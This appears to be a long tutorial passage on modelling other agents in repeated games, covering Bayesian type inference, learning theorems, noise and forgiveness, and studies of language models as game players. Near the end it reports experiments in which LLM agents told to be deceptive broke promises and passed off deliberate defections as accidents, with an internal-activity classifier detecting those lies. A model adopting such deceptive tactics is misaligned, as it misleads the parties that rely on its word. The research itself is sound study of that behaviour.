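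Suppose Ann thinks Bob could be one of three types. A steady Bob hunts the stag 90% of the time whatever she does, a copier repeats her last move 90% of the time, and a cautious Bob hunts the stag 20% of the time. Ann hunts the stag in week 1 and takes the hare in week 2. Bob hunts the stag in week 2 and takes the hare in week 3.

| Type of Bob | Initial probability | Chance of stag in week 2 | Chance of hare in week 3 | Product | Final probability |
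|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.09 |
| Copier | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.324 | 0.83 |
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.08 |

Bob's choice to hunt the stag in week 2 didn't help Ann tell whether he was the steady type or the copier, since both would probably have hunted it. She could tell them apart only because she had changed her own move. She now expects Bob to hunt the stag with probability 0.84 in a week after she hunts it, and 0.18 in a week after she takes the hare. A plain count of his two actions would give 0.5 in both cases.

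A type can be anything that gives a probability for each action, including a level of reasoning or a program whose workings the agent can't see. Like a level-k model, a type needs some noise, so that a single mistake by the other agent doesn't rule it out.

### Learned predictors

Counts are little help in new situations, and a list of types includes only those its author thought of. A trained predictor may do better in both respects. Albrecht and Stone's survey includes agents that model others with decision trees, neural networks or finite automata, which are simple machines that move between a few internal states after each observation. An automaton needs only two states to copy Ann's last move. But learning an automaton from observations is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly.

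Some agents instead look for similar past situations, such as a moment in robot soccer when the ball and players were in nearly the same positions, and predict the same action. Others estimate what the other agent wants and predict that it will pursue it. An estimate of goals is more useful than a record of actions for predicting behaviour in new situations, provided that the other agent pursues its goals competently.

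Learned predictors often need a lot of data, and designers usually train them before the interaction, which makes them hard to revise once it starts. A language model is also trained in advance, but it can use the history of the current game in its prompt to adjust its forecast without any change to its weights.

### Missing types, changing policies and opponents that learn

The probabilities of the types always add up to 1, so some type gets the highest probability even if none of them is right. Suppose Ann considers only the steady and the cautious Bob, at 0.5 each, while the real Bob tosses a coin every week. After 20 weeks he has hunted the stag ten times. One stag and one hare together have probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the steady type and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under the cautious type. After ten such pairs, the odds favour the cautious type by (0.16/0.09)^10, or about 315 to 1. Ann is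 now 99.7% sure that Bob hunts the stag 20% of the time, although he did so in half of the weeks she watched, and more data of the same kind would make her surer.

Bob's policy may also change. Suppose he hunts the stag for 50 weeks and then switches to the hare for good. If Ann uses fictitious play with starting counts of 1 for each animal, her estimate of the probability that he hunts the stag takes 34 weeks to fall below 0.6, the point at which she should stop hunting the stag. Several methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey therefore give recent actions more weight. If the weight of each observation shrinks by a fifth every week, her estimate falls below 0.6 after three weeks. The estimate is also noisier, because it never contains more information than nine equally weighted observations would. If Bob always hunted the stag with probability 0.7, her estimate would typically be off by about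 0.15, and she would often take the hare by mistake.

An opponent that learns changes in response to Ann, so she has to predict how her own moves will affect it. The opponent may also have a reason to mislead her. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) contains an example in which a player gets 13 in the one-round equilibrium for her actual payoffs, but 15 if she plays as she would with different payoffs. If the player is patient enough, she can gain by teaching her opponent something false about what she wants. An opponent who took her behaviour at face value would predict her moves correctly but misjudge her goals.

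### The limits of rational learning

Suppose that Ann and Bob both start with beliefs about the other's policy, update them by Bayes' rule, and best-respond to them. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies this kind of learning in an infinitely repeated game where players know their own payoffs, see every action, and value future payoffs less than present ones. It proves that if the players' beliefs are compatible with their actual strategies, they eventually predict the future of the game accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

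Compatible beliefs never give zero probability to something that can really happen. In an earlier version of the paper, Kalai and Lehrer give a simpler sufficient condition. Each player's belief must contain a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability, however small, for the opponent's actual strategy. This is enough because it limits the total error in the player's predictions. If Ann gives Bob's true policy a probability of w, then the probability she gives to any sequence of his actions is at least w times its true probability. Her predictions can't keep being badly wrong, because her probability for the whole sequence would then fall below that minimum.

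The theorem guarantees accurate predictions only of what actually happens in the game. Two hunters who take the hare every week soon predict each other perfectly, but neither learns how the other would respond to an attempt at the stag.

The grain of truth is also harder to supply than it looks. Bob's actual policy is that of a learner who best-responds to his beliefs about Ann. Her set of policies therefore has to include learners like him, and his has to include learners like her. Nachbar showed in 1997 that many natural sets can't do this. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) summarises the result as a conflict between four properties that one might want from a set of policies:

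- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: the set still contains a policy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- Purity: for any policy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic policy that uses only actions to which the first gives a reasonable chance.
- Consistency: each player can find something close to a best response within the set.

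No set has all four properties if the game meets two conditions. First, no player has an action that is at least as good as every other whatever the opponent does. Second, the highest payoff a player can guarantee with one fixed action is lower than the lowest payoff an opponent can hold her to when she responds as well as possible. Matching pennies meets both conditions and shows why the properties conflict. If each player used a deterministic policy that the other had learned to predict, both would have to win every round, which is impossible because each round has only one winner.

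The theorem doesn't apply to the stag hunt, because Ann can guarantee herself 6 by taking the hare, and Bob can keep her from getting more than 6 by taking the hare himself. It does apply when two people each choose one of two meeting places and get nothing if they choose differently. Learners can therefore run into this problem even when they want the same thing.

A rational player has a reason to randomise only if her actions are worth exactly the same to her. Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of Predicting*, studied very simple games in which the players don't know each other's exact payoffs, such as matching pennies with a small random amount from a continuous distribution added to each payoff. Exact ties then essentially never occur, so rational players almost never randomise, yet a player who doesn't randomise loses to anyone who can predict her. Foster and Young proved that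 rational players in these games almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

These results don't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which only describes what happens if the players' beliefs are suitable. Suitable sets exist in theory. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) both build one with reflective oracles, idealised devices also used in the theory of agents that predict themselves. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the 2016 set because that set lacks purity. A designer can't run such a construction in practice, and so can't assume that two agents will come to understand each other just because both update correctly.

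### Testing a model of another agent

Ann could have noticed that her cautious model of the coin-tossing Bob was wrong. If he hunted the stag 20% of the time, the chance of him hunting it in ten or more of 20 weeks would be only 0.26%. Updating over types does not include this calculation, because it compares the types only with each other.

That check works because the model predicts the same 20% every week. Most models predict different probabilities after different histories, so the agent can't compare an overall frequency with a fixed number. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) developed a five-step test for the general case in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*

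1. Record the other agent's actions, along with the probabilities that the model gave for each step beforehand.
2. Make up a comparison sequence by drawing an action from the model at each step of the same history.
3. Score how well each of the two sequences fits the model, and take the difference between the scores, averaged over the interaction so far.
4. Draw more sequences from the model, for example 50, and compare each with the sequence from step 2 in the same way. The results show how large a difference chance alone would produce if the model were right.
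5. Fit a bell-shaped curve that can lean to either side to these results. Reject the model if the curve's height at the real difference is less than 1% of its peak.

One of their scores divides the probability the model gave to the observed action by the probability it gave to its most likely action. For a copier who copies 90% of the time, each copied move scores 1 and each exception scores 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Another score compares how often each action occurred with the model's average prediction for it. The agent can combine several scores, which helps because each one misses some kinds of error.

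Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the method on agents that drew each action from a new random distribution and ignored what others did. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps, half with a correct model and half with a wrong one. With most combinations of scores, the test made the right decision close to 100% of the time, whether the agents had two actions or 20. On its own, the overall-frequency score was very bad at catching wrong models, because all these agents' action frequencies even out in the long run. Each step took less than 10 milliseconds, even when it included fitting the curve.

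The test was less reliable with agents that adapt to others. In 78 two-player games, it usually accepted correct models but often failed to reject wrong ones. Some of these agents followed decision trees in which each branch depends on the other player's past moves. The testing agent saw only the branches its own moves led to, so a model that was wrong only about other branches passed. When the testing agent moved at random, the test detected many more errors in models of these agents. It still missed many wrong models of agents that ran on neural networks, partly because two different networks can behave almost identically.

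An agent that rejects its model of another agent still doesn't know which model is right, and if it repeats the test after every move, it will sometimes reject a correct model by chance. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that it switch to another model or a cautious default plan if the rejections persist, and they recommend combining the test result with other evidence.

### From history to forecast in language models

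A language model in a repeated game has to forecast the opponent's next action from the history, work out the best response to that forecast, and then play it. Its score alone isn't enough to tell which step went wrong. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used a game of hide-and-seek to separate the steps. In each of 50 rounds, a seeker and a hider simultaneously choose one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider gets the opposite.

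The opponents were programs with known rules. The simplest learner among them estimated how often the other player chose each place, and more advanced ones also modelled how such a learner would reason. Xie and colleagues could use the rules to calculate the true probability of each opponent's next move and each opponent's prediction of the language model's move.

Success depended heavily on the opponent. In one role, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 48 out of 50 points against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. Against the most advanced learner in the main comparison, the same model lost an average of 13.0 points per match as seeker and 16.1 as hider. The version with 3 billion parameters lost less, averaging 4.9 points as seeker and 11.1 as hider.

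Better play didn't require better forecasts. Fine-tuning on correct moves raised the 7-billion-parameter version's average score as seeker against that learner from −13.5 to 2.3. A related version, also trained to name the opponent's strategy, played better too, but its forecasts on six recorded histories were less accurate than a constant answer of 0.5. This is possible because, in a game with two places, every forecast on the correct side of 0.5 leads to the same move.

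Xie and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 on 54 decisions from six recorded matches. The model forecast the opponent's moves once with its own estimate of what the opponent believed, and once with the opponent's true belief. With the true belief, the mean squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.043 to 0.015, or from a typical error of about 21 percentage points to about 12. The share of decisions in which GPT-5.4 chose the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%.

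The test was small and used fixed histories, so it didn't measure points in live play. The true belief also reveals much of the answer. A hider who expects the seeker to look on the left will probably go right, so a seeker who knows this expectation has only one step left to work out.

Further tests of GPT-5.4 suggest that the difficulty lies in inference. When the model had the opponent's exact rules and starting state, it calculated the probability of the next move to within 0.001 in 96.3% of 54 decisions, so it could do the arithmetic. In 24 other matches, where it had only the history, its error was about 0.06. Asking it to report the opponent's belief as well as a forecast made no clear difference, and the reported beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess of 0.5. A separate predictor, trained on other matches of this kind, reached an error of 0.019 with the same observations.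 The histories therefore contained useful evidence that GPT-5.4 didn't extract, although the predictor had the advantage of training.

Training on forecasts helped Qwen2.5-7B, but mainly when the prompt also described the opponent. Its error was 0.012 when the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it didn't. Xie and colleagues then continued the training in two ways. When half the examples omitted the description, the error on histories alone was 0.034, compared with 0.049 when every example included it. The forecasts improved for the two more advanced learners and got worse for the simplest one. A designer who wants an agent to infer types should therefore include training examples that omit the description, and check the results separately for each kind of opponent.

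### From belief to action

A model can also have good information about an opponent and fail to use it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*) trained linear probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B during games. These probes are simple statistical models that estimate a quantity, such as the probability that the opponent will play action A, from a network's middle layers. The researchers also asked the language models for the same information in words. Across repeated matrix games, a version of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor, the probes were more accurate than the language models' own answers for four of five hidden quantities. The exception was the secret word in the word game, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout.

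In the matrix games, each player had two actions and the opponent chose from a fixed distribution. Sobotka and colleagues decoded each model's belief about the opponent, then compared the model's expected payoff with the payoff from the best response to that belief. The best response earned more in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on its decoded belief would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

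The 95% figure is a share of games and doesn't measure the size of the gain. The main comparison also used the model's probabilities for both actions, so a model that gave the worse action even a small chance would count as having room to improve. However, Sobotka and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when they considered only each model's most likely action.

The decoded belief was also close to a simple count. A linear predictor trained on the raw history, without a language model, estimated the opponent's policy almost as well as the probe. The task the models failed at in these games was therefore little more than fictitious play. The probes give stronger evidence of hidden knowledge for quantities that require more calculation, such as the game's equilibrium. For these quantities, the raw-history predictor did no better than chance, and the probe did clearly better.

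Some of the failure came from Llama's preference for the letter A when the prompt asked for a single letter with no explanation. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. This preference persisted even when B came first in the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly, pushing it towards a different belief about the opponent. In the matrix games, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the decoded beliefs did influence the choices, but weakly.

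Models updated their beliefs less accurately as games went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in a model's internal belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama's beliefs changed by about the right amount at first, but later changed too little in response to new evidence.

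Newer models did better, although Sobotka and colleagues could test only their stated beliefs because the companies don't give access to the models' internal activity. If GPT-5.4 mini had acted on its stated beliefs, it would have earned more in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, stated more accurate beliefs in most tests and showed little preference for particular letters. Their updates also drifted away from Bayes' rule, but more slowly. Stronger models than these are now available, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to current agents.

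### Mistaking tit-for-tat for constant defection

Written reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct belief. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed programs. It saw only the last ten rounds, and the prompt gave the game a 70% chance of continuing after each round.

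Two of the programs react to the model. Tit-for-tat cooperates first, then repeats the model's last move, and "grim" cooperates until the model defects, then always defects. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it which program it was facing and what it would do, and recorded the probabilities of its answers. The table compares its answers before and after the whole chain of reasoning.

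| Opponent | Correct identification: before / after | Probability of the best action: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% / 88% | 27% / 83% |
| Always defects | 91% / 96% | 34% / 94% |
| Chooses at random | 0% / 26% | 32% / 87% |
| Grim | 10% / 21% | 41% / 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% / 51% | 71% / 35% |

Reasoning helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat, where it halved the probability of the best action, cooperation. The model rarely recognised the random player but still acted well against it, because defecting is the best reply to random play and the model tended to defect when it was unsure. This tendency also led it to defect against tit-for-tat, which defected in return, and as these rounds accumulated the model increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects. Its average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73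 in the last ten.

In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up wrong about its opponent's strategy, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier in the same chain of reasoning. In one such round, it noticed one of its own earlier defections in the history, abandoned the correct answer over the next few sentences, and became more inclined to defect. The study tested only one mid-sized model, so larger ones may recover more easily.

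Some of these errors were unavoidable given what the model could see. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible history is the same whether the opponent plays tit-for-tat or always defects, so the model has to cooperate to find out which it is facing. Suppose it cooperates for two rounds, because tit-for-tat responds a round late, and keeps cooperating only if the opponent has started to cooperate too. With a 70% chance of each further round, this plan earns an average of 7.0 against tit-for-tat and 1.6 against constant defection, while defecting throughout earns 3.3 against either. The plan is better than defecting throughout if the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 0.32. The model would have to estimate that probability from its prior or from earlier rounds, which its prompt no longer showed.

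## How to tell hostile intent from accident or bad luck

Inferring another agent's policy from its moves is harder when those moves can go wrong, or when the observer sees only a result that chance also affects. Economists encountered this problem when studying cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high. A member that sees the price fall can't tell whether demand was weak or another member sold more than its share.

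### Price wars that nobody caused

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members never see each other's output. They see only the market price, which depends on total output and random changes in demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. While the price stays above it, each firm produces its restricted share. When the price falls below it, they all switch to the higher output of ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then return to their restricted shares.

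Suppose a firm earns 10 a month when every firm limits its output, 12 in a month when it alone overproduces, and 6 a month during a price war, which lasts five months. Weak demand alone pushes the price below the trigger in 10% of normal months, and one firm's cheating raises that chance to 40%. If firms value each month's profit 5% less than the previous month's, a price war costs each of them about 12. Cheating for a month therefore earns a firm an extra 2 but adds an expected loss of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, so no firm cheats.

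Every firm can work this out, so when the price is low, they infer only that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, a firm could gain 2 by overproducing at no risk, and the agreement would collapse. Once the war has begun, no firm can gain by holding back alone while the others produce more. The firms are following a rule that makes cheating unprofitable, whether or not they believe a rival cheated, so they occasionally fight a war that nobody deserved.

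Green and Porter note that in their model, repeated price wars are part of how a successful cartel works, although outside observers may take them as a sign that firms keep failing to form one. Similarly, a spell of retaliation between two AI agents doesn't prove that either acted in bad faith. The firms all see the same price, so they start and end each war together, an advantage that many agents lack.

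### Tit-for-tat with accidents

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers usually model accidents as *noise*, a small probability ε that a player's intended move flips to the opposite one. Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat, each copying the other's previous move. With the standard payoffs, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Bob defects once by accident. Ann defects in the next round, while Bob copies her earlier cooperation. Bob then copies her defection, and they keep taking turns defecting, averaging 2.5 each per round.

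Another accident can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common, and each player averages 2.25. This holds for any noise rate above zero, because rarer accidents only delay each change. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance drops drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels.

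Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity. A player of *generous tit-for-tat* cooperates when the other player cooperates, but forgives each defection with a fixed probability. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses a probability of 10% in its tournaments. The table gives long-run average payoffs per round with 5% noise.

| Chance of forgiving a defection | Each of two players who use the rule | A constant defector who meets the rule |
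|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 10% | 2.67 | 1.66 |
| 33% | 2.86 | 2.45 |
| 50% | 2.90 | 3.01 |

Even a little forgiveness recovers much of the loss, but too much invites exploitation. A constant defector earns more against a player who forgives half of all defections than another generous player would. Forgiving less than half does not make defection profitable, as Molander also found.

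### How people respond to noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested 384 people in a noisy prisoner's dilemma, in which the computer sometimes flipped a player's move. After every round, the game continued with probability 7/8. Players learned when the computer had flipped their own move, but not when it had flipped their partner's. In the version that most favoured cooperation, a player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 8.

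| Noise | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating | Cooperated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

People were more patient when accidents could happen, and many wrote afterwards that they had attributed a partner's first defection to error. About two-thirds of players in these noisy games used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with about a quarter in games without noise.

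In the noisiest version of this game, the highest-scoring strategy that people used was "tit-for-two-tats", which defects only after two defections in a row. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that it earned 29.7 points per game, slightly more than tit-for-tat (29.0) and much more than constant defection (21.0). Even so, an estimated 23% of players always defected. Many of them hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more points.

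The stakes also mattered. When cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, constant defection was both the most common strategy and the most profitable. How much people gave away in a separate task did not predict their patience, which suggests they were patient more for strategic reasons than out of kindness. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

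### The probability that a defection was an accident

Generous tit-for-tat forgives deliberate defections as often as accidental ones. An agent that infers intent can treat them differently. Let p be the probability, before Bob moves, that he means to cooperate. If Ann then sees a defection, Bayes' rule divides the blame between intent and accident, much as it did between a lazy partner and a hard task:

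P(meant to cooperate | defected) = εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

With 5% noise and a prior p of 0.90, the probability of an accident is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32. Ann should conclude that Bob probably meant to defect, even though she had been 90% sure that he would cooperate. With a prior of 0.97, the probability rises to 0.63, and an accident is the better explanation. The two explanations are equally likely when εp = (1 − ε)(1 − p), which simplifies to p = 1 − ε. If Ann forgives only when an accident is more likely, she should therefore forgive when p is above 1 − ε, which means that deliberate defections are rarer than accidents.

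An opponent who knows this rule can abuse it. With 5% noise, Bob could defect on purpose in 4% of rounds, and Ann would excuse every defection if she judged each one separately. She could still catch him by counting his defections. They would occur in 8.6% of rounds instead of 5%, or about 43 times in 500 rounds instead of 25, and noise alone is very unlikely to produce that many.

The rule also leaves out payoffs. The firms in Green and Porter's model punish even when they are certain that nobody cheated, because forgiveness would make cheating profitable. An agent may also have reason to forgive a defection that was probably deliberate, if retaliating would start a long feud.

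### Intentions as hidden states

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that infers intentions during play. It models the prisoner's dilemma as a POMDP in which the hidden state is what both players meant to do and the observation is what they actually did. The agent is given the noise rate and learns how its opponent reacts by counting transitions between the intentions it infers.

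The agent chooses its moves by *active inference*, a framework from theoretical neuroscience. It scores each plan by its expected payoff and by how much it would reveal about the opponent's current intention and policy. The comparison agent uses the same method but treats executed moves as the state, so it has no variable for what the opponent intended.

Mahadew and Shock tested both agents at noise rates from 0 to 25%, with 30 random seeds and 5,000 steps per run. Each agent played against a copy of itself, tit-for-tat, or *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after a payoff of 0 or 1.

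Mahadew and Shock report that the agent that infers intent had a steady advantage against tit-for-tat, although the two agents converged at 25% noise. With 10% noise, the agent that infers intent explored at first, learned most about its opponent between turns 15 and 25, and then settled at a probability of cooperating of about 0.9. However, the advantage seems small. In their shorter runs to choose the agents' settings, the average scores of the selected versions differed by at most 0.04 points per turn at any noise rate up to 25%.

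Part of the advantage may also come from information rather than design, because only one agent knew the noise rate. Mahadew and Shock acknowledge this and note that the simpler agent recovers much of the difference when its initial beliefs reflect the noise. The full agent also relied on two terms that reward information. When they removed these terms, neither agent achieved mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in more than 20% of rounds, compared with 70% for the full agent at 10% noise.

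Inferring intent did not help against win-stay, lose-shift. This strategy alternates between cooperation and defection against a constant defector, who therefore gets 5 and 1 in turn. That averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. With any noise, both agents learned to exploit this opponent, though the more forgiving agent took slightly longer. The advantage of inferring intent also largely disappeared in a stag hunt. A hunter has no reason to betray a partner who goes for the stag, so it matters less whether a failure to cooperate was deliberate.

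### How many defections to excuse

An agent that plans several rounds ahead can judge a whole series of moves at once. Mahadew and Shock compare two explanations of h rounds in which the opponent defected k times. Either the opponent meant to cooperate throughout, which has a prior probability of p^h, or it meant to defect throughout, to which they give the remaining probability. The largest number of defections that the agent should excuse is

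k* = ⌊½ × (h + ln[p^h / (1 − p^h)] / ln[(1 − ε) / ε])⌋,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The first term, h/2, is the number at which the moves alone favour neither explanation. The second term raises or lowers this number according to the agent's trust in its opponent.

With three rounds, a prior of 0.9 and noise of 0.1, p^h is 0.729, which gives odds of 0.729/0.271, or 2.69. Since ln(2.69) is 0.99 and ln(0.9/0.1) is 2.20, the threshold is (3 + 0.99/2.20)/2, or 1.73, so the agent excuses one defection. The cooperative explanation is about 24 times as likely as the hostile one after one defection, but the hostile explanation is about three times as likely after two.

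The formula doesn't account for an opponent that meant to defect only once. If intentions are independent from round to round, including such cases lowers the probability that all three moves were meant as cooperation to 49%, so the agent would narrowly refuse to excuse even one defection. Mahadew and Shock prove that allowing for mixed intentions never raises the number of defections excused, and they find that it lowers the number by at most one in the cases they checked.

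### When both agents infer intent

Two copies of the agent cooperated almost perfectly without noise, and at 5% noise they cooperated more than two copies of the simpler agent did. Between 10% and 15% noise, their cooperation collapsed and their scores fell below those of the simpler agent, whose cooperation declined gradually. The table shows what the agents had learned after 500 steps, where p is the probability that the opponent keeps cooperating after both players meant to cooperate.

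| Noise | Learned p | Chance of five cooperative intentions in a row (p^5) | Defections excused in five rounds | Mutual cooperation over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 0.79 | 2 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.61 | 2 | 60% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.26 | 2 | 25% |

According to Mahadew and Shock, the agents collapsed because hostility had become common. The agents had not become worse at telling accidents from hostility, since the number of defections excused is the same in every row. An accident, or a few close together, first leads one agent to conclude that the other is hostile and to defect on purpose. The other agent correctly recognises this defection as deliberate and retaliates. Both then add deliberate defections to their counts, which lowers p and makes each less likely to excuse the next accident.

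Tit-for-tat interrupts this process because it holds no beliefs about its partner that an accident could distort. It responds to a defection once and goes back to cooperating as soon as its partner does. Two agents that draw inferences about each other also have no agreed date for returning to cooperation, unlike the cartel, which sets one for ending a price war. Each agent assumes the other's policy is fixed, but both policies change in response to each other.

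Mahadew and Shock describe the collapse as a property of mutual inference, but their other results show that it also depends on the agents' starting beliefs. At 15% noise, two agents that started with beliefs favouring reciprocity achieved mutual cooperation in 71% of rounds, compared with 26% for agents with neutral beliefs. Two players who always meant to cooperate would reach only 72%, because accidents would spoil the other rounds. Slower learning also helped. In the runs used to choose settings, agents that planned five steps ahead at 5% noise cooperated in 82% of rounds when they revised their model every 50 steps, but in only 16% when they revised it every five. A designer who expects an agent to meet others like itself can therefore reduce the risk by giving it a prior that favours reciprocity and having it revise that prior slowly.

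### Language models under noise

An agent that meets a language model usually has to estimate the noise rate as well. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured how often several models departed from the standard strategy that each most resembled. The rates ranged from 7.3% to 21.2% of rounds, even though nobody was flipping the models' moves. Suppose these departures were accidents, and an agent was 90% sure that its partner meant to cooperate. A defection would then have a 41% chance of being accidental at the lower rate and a 71% chance at the higher, so the agent should be more forgiving with some models than with others. But according to the paper, random flips only crudely describe why a language model departs from a rule.

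*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma where 10% of moves flipped. The agents had instructions to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive, and could send messages in some games but not others. In one game without messages, a neutral agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, like a pair of tit-for-tat players, and ended up both defecting every round. Across the games, neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time without messages and 22% with them.

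Messages helped honest agents explain what they meant, but deceptive agents used them to pass off deliberate defections as accidents. Deceptive agents chose to defect after 83% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1% for neutral agents. With 10% noise, a deceptive agent is therefore about seven times as likely as a neutral one to break a promise. A partner should be able to excuse the first broken promise from an agent it trusts and still become suspicious after two or three.

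Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity distinguishes lies from accidents. Of 1,261 rounds in which a deceptive agent broke a promise to cooperate, only 25 were accidents. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated the two groups perfectly, while one trained on its written reasoning did no better than chance. The first classifier used activity from the moment when the model was stating its choice, which makes its perfect result less surprising. A platform that records each agent's intended action before carrying it out could make the same distinction without a classifier.

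Other studies measure forgiveness without testing whether a model can recognise an accident. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) describes models as generous in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, but no moves were flipped by accident, so the models had no accidents to recognise. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), some matches had 10% noise, but the language models only wrote strategies in advance for programs to play, so the results can show how well a model plans for accidents but not how it interprets one during play.

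An apology can also be evidence of intent, if agents that meant no harm are more likely to offer one or to act on it. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of identical models how a previous round had ended, let them apologise, and then asked for their next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent exploited it, yet went on defecting even when the opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after mutual cooperation. In a second experiment, models could attach compensation to an apology. After one player had defected alone, apologies with compensation were followed by mutual cooperation when they came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Claude or Mistral. An agent therefore can't give every apology the same weight, even when compensation is attached, and needs to learn what each partner usually does after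 apologising.

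## How to act when the model of the other agent may be wrong

An agent can update its beliefs carefully and still have a poor model of the agent it faces. The types it considers may not include the true one, or the other agent may change or try to mislead it. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that even when the opponent's strategy is fixed, existing methods don't guarantee that the model approaches that strategy, however long the two play. The agent therefore has to decide how far to rely on its model and how much to guard against being wrong.

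### Best response and maximin

Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies for a stake of 1, and Ann wins if the coins match. Her model says that Bob shows heads 70% of the time. If she shows heads with probability x and he does so with probability q, her average payoff per round is

(2x − 1) × (2q − 1).

Ann's simplest policy is the best response to her posterior, which is her belief after all her updates. She always shows heads, which earns 0.4 a round if her model is right. No policy does better against the Bob she expects, but if he anticipates her and always shows tails, she loses 1 a round. In a single round, the best response also doesn't depend on how much evidence supports the 70%, so Ann would show heads whether she had watched ten coins or ten thousand.

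The opposite choice is *maximin*, or security, play, which makes the worst-case expected payoff as high as possible. Ann's maximin policy is to show heads half the time, which averages 0 whatever Bob does. She needs no model of Bob for this, but she gives up the 0.4 she could have earned. She can also choose a policy between these two.

| Ann's chance of showing heads | Average payoff if the model is right | Average payoff if Bob counters her |
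|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.04 | −0.1 |
| 75% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 100% | 0.4 | −1 |

The losses in the last column are each policy's *exploitability*, which is how much more it can lose against its worst-case opponent than the safest policy can. Showing heads 55% of the time has an exploitability of 0.1.

In any two-player zero-sum game, the maximin policies are also the Nash equilibrium policies, so equilibrium play is safe even if the opponent isn't playing an equilibrium. In *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) call equilibrium play "play not to lose" and the best response "play to win".

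### Restricted Nash response

Ann can allow for error by adding another possibility to her beliefs. Suppose Bob follows the model with probability c, and otherwise knows her policy and counters it. If she favours heads, her average payoff is

(2x − 1) × [0.4c − (1 − c)] = (2x − 1) × (1.4c − 1).

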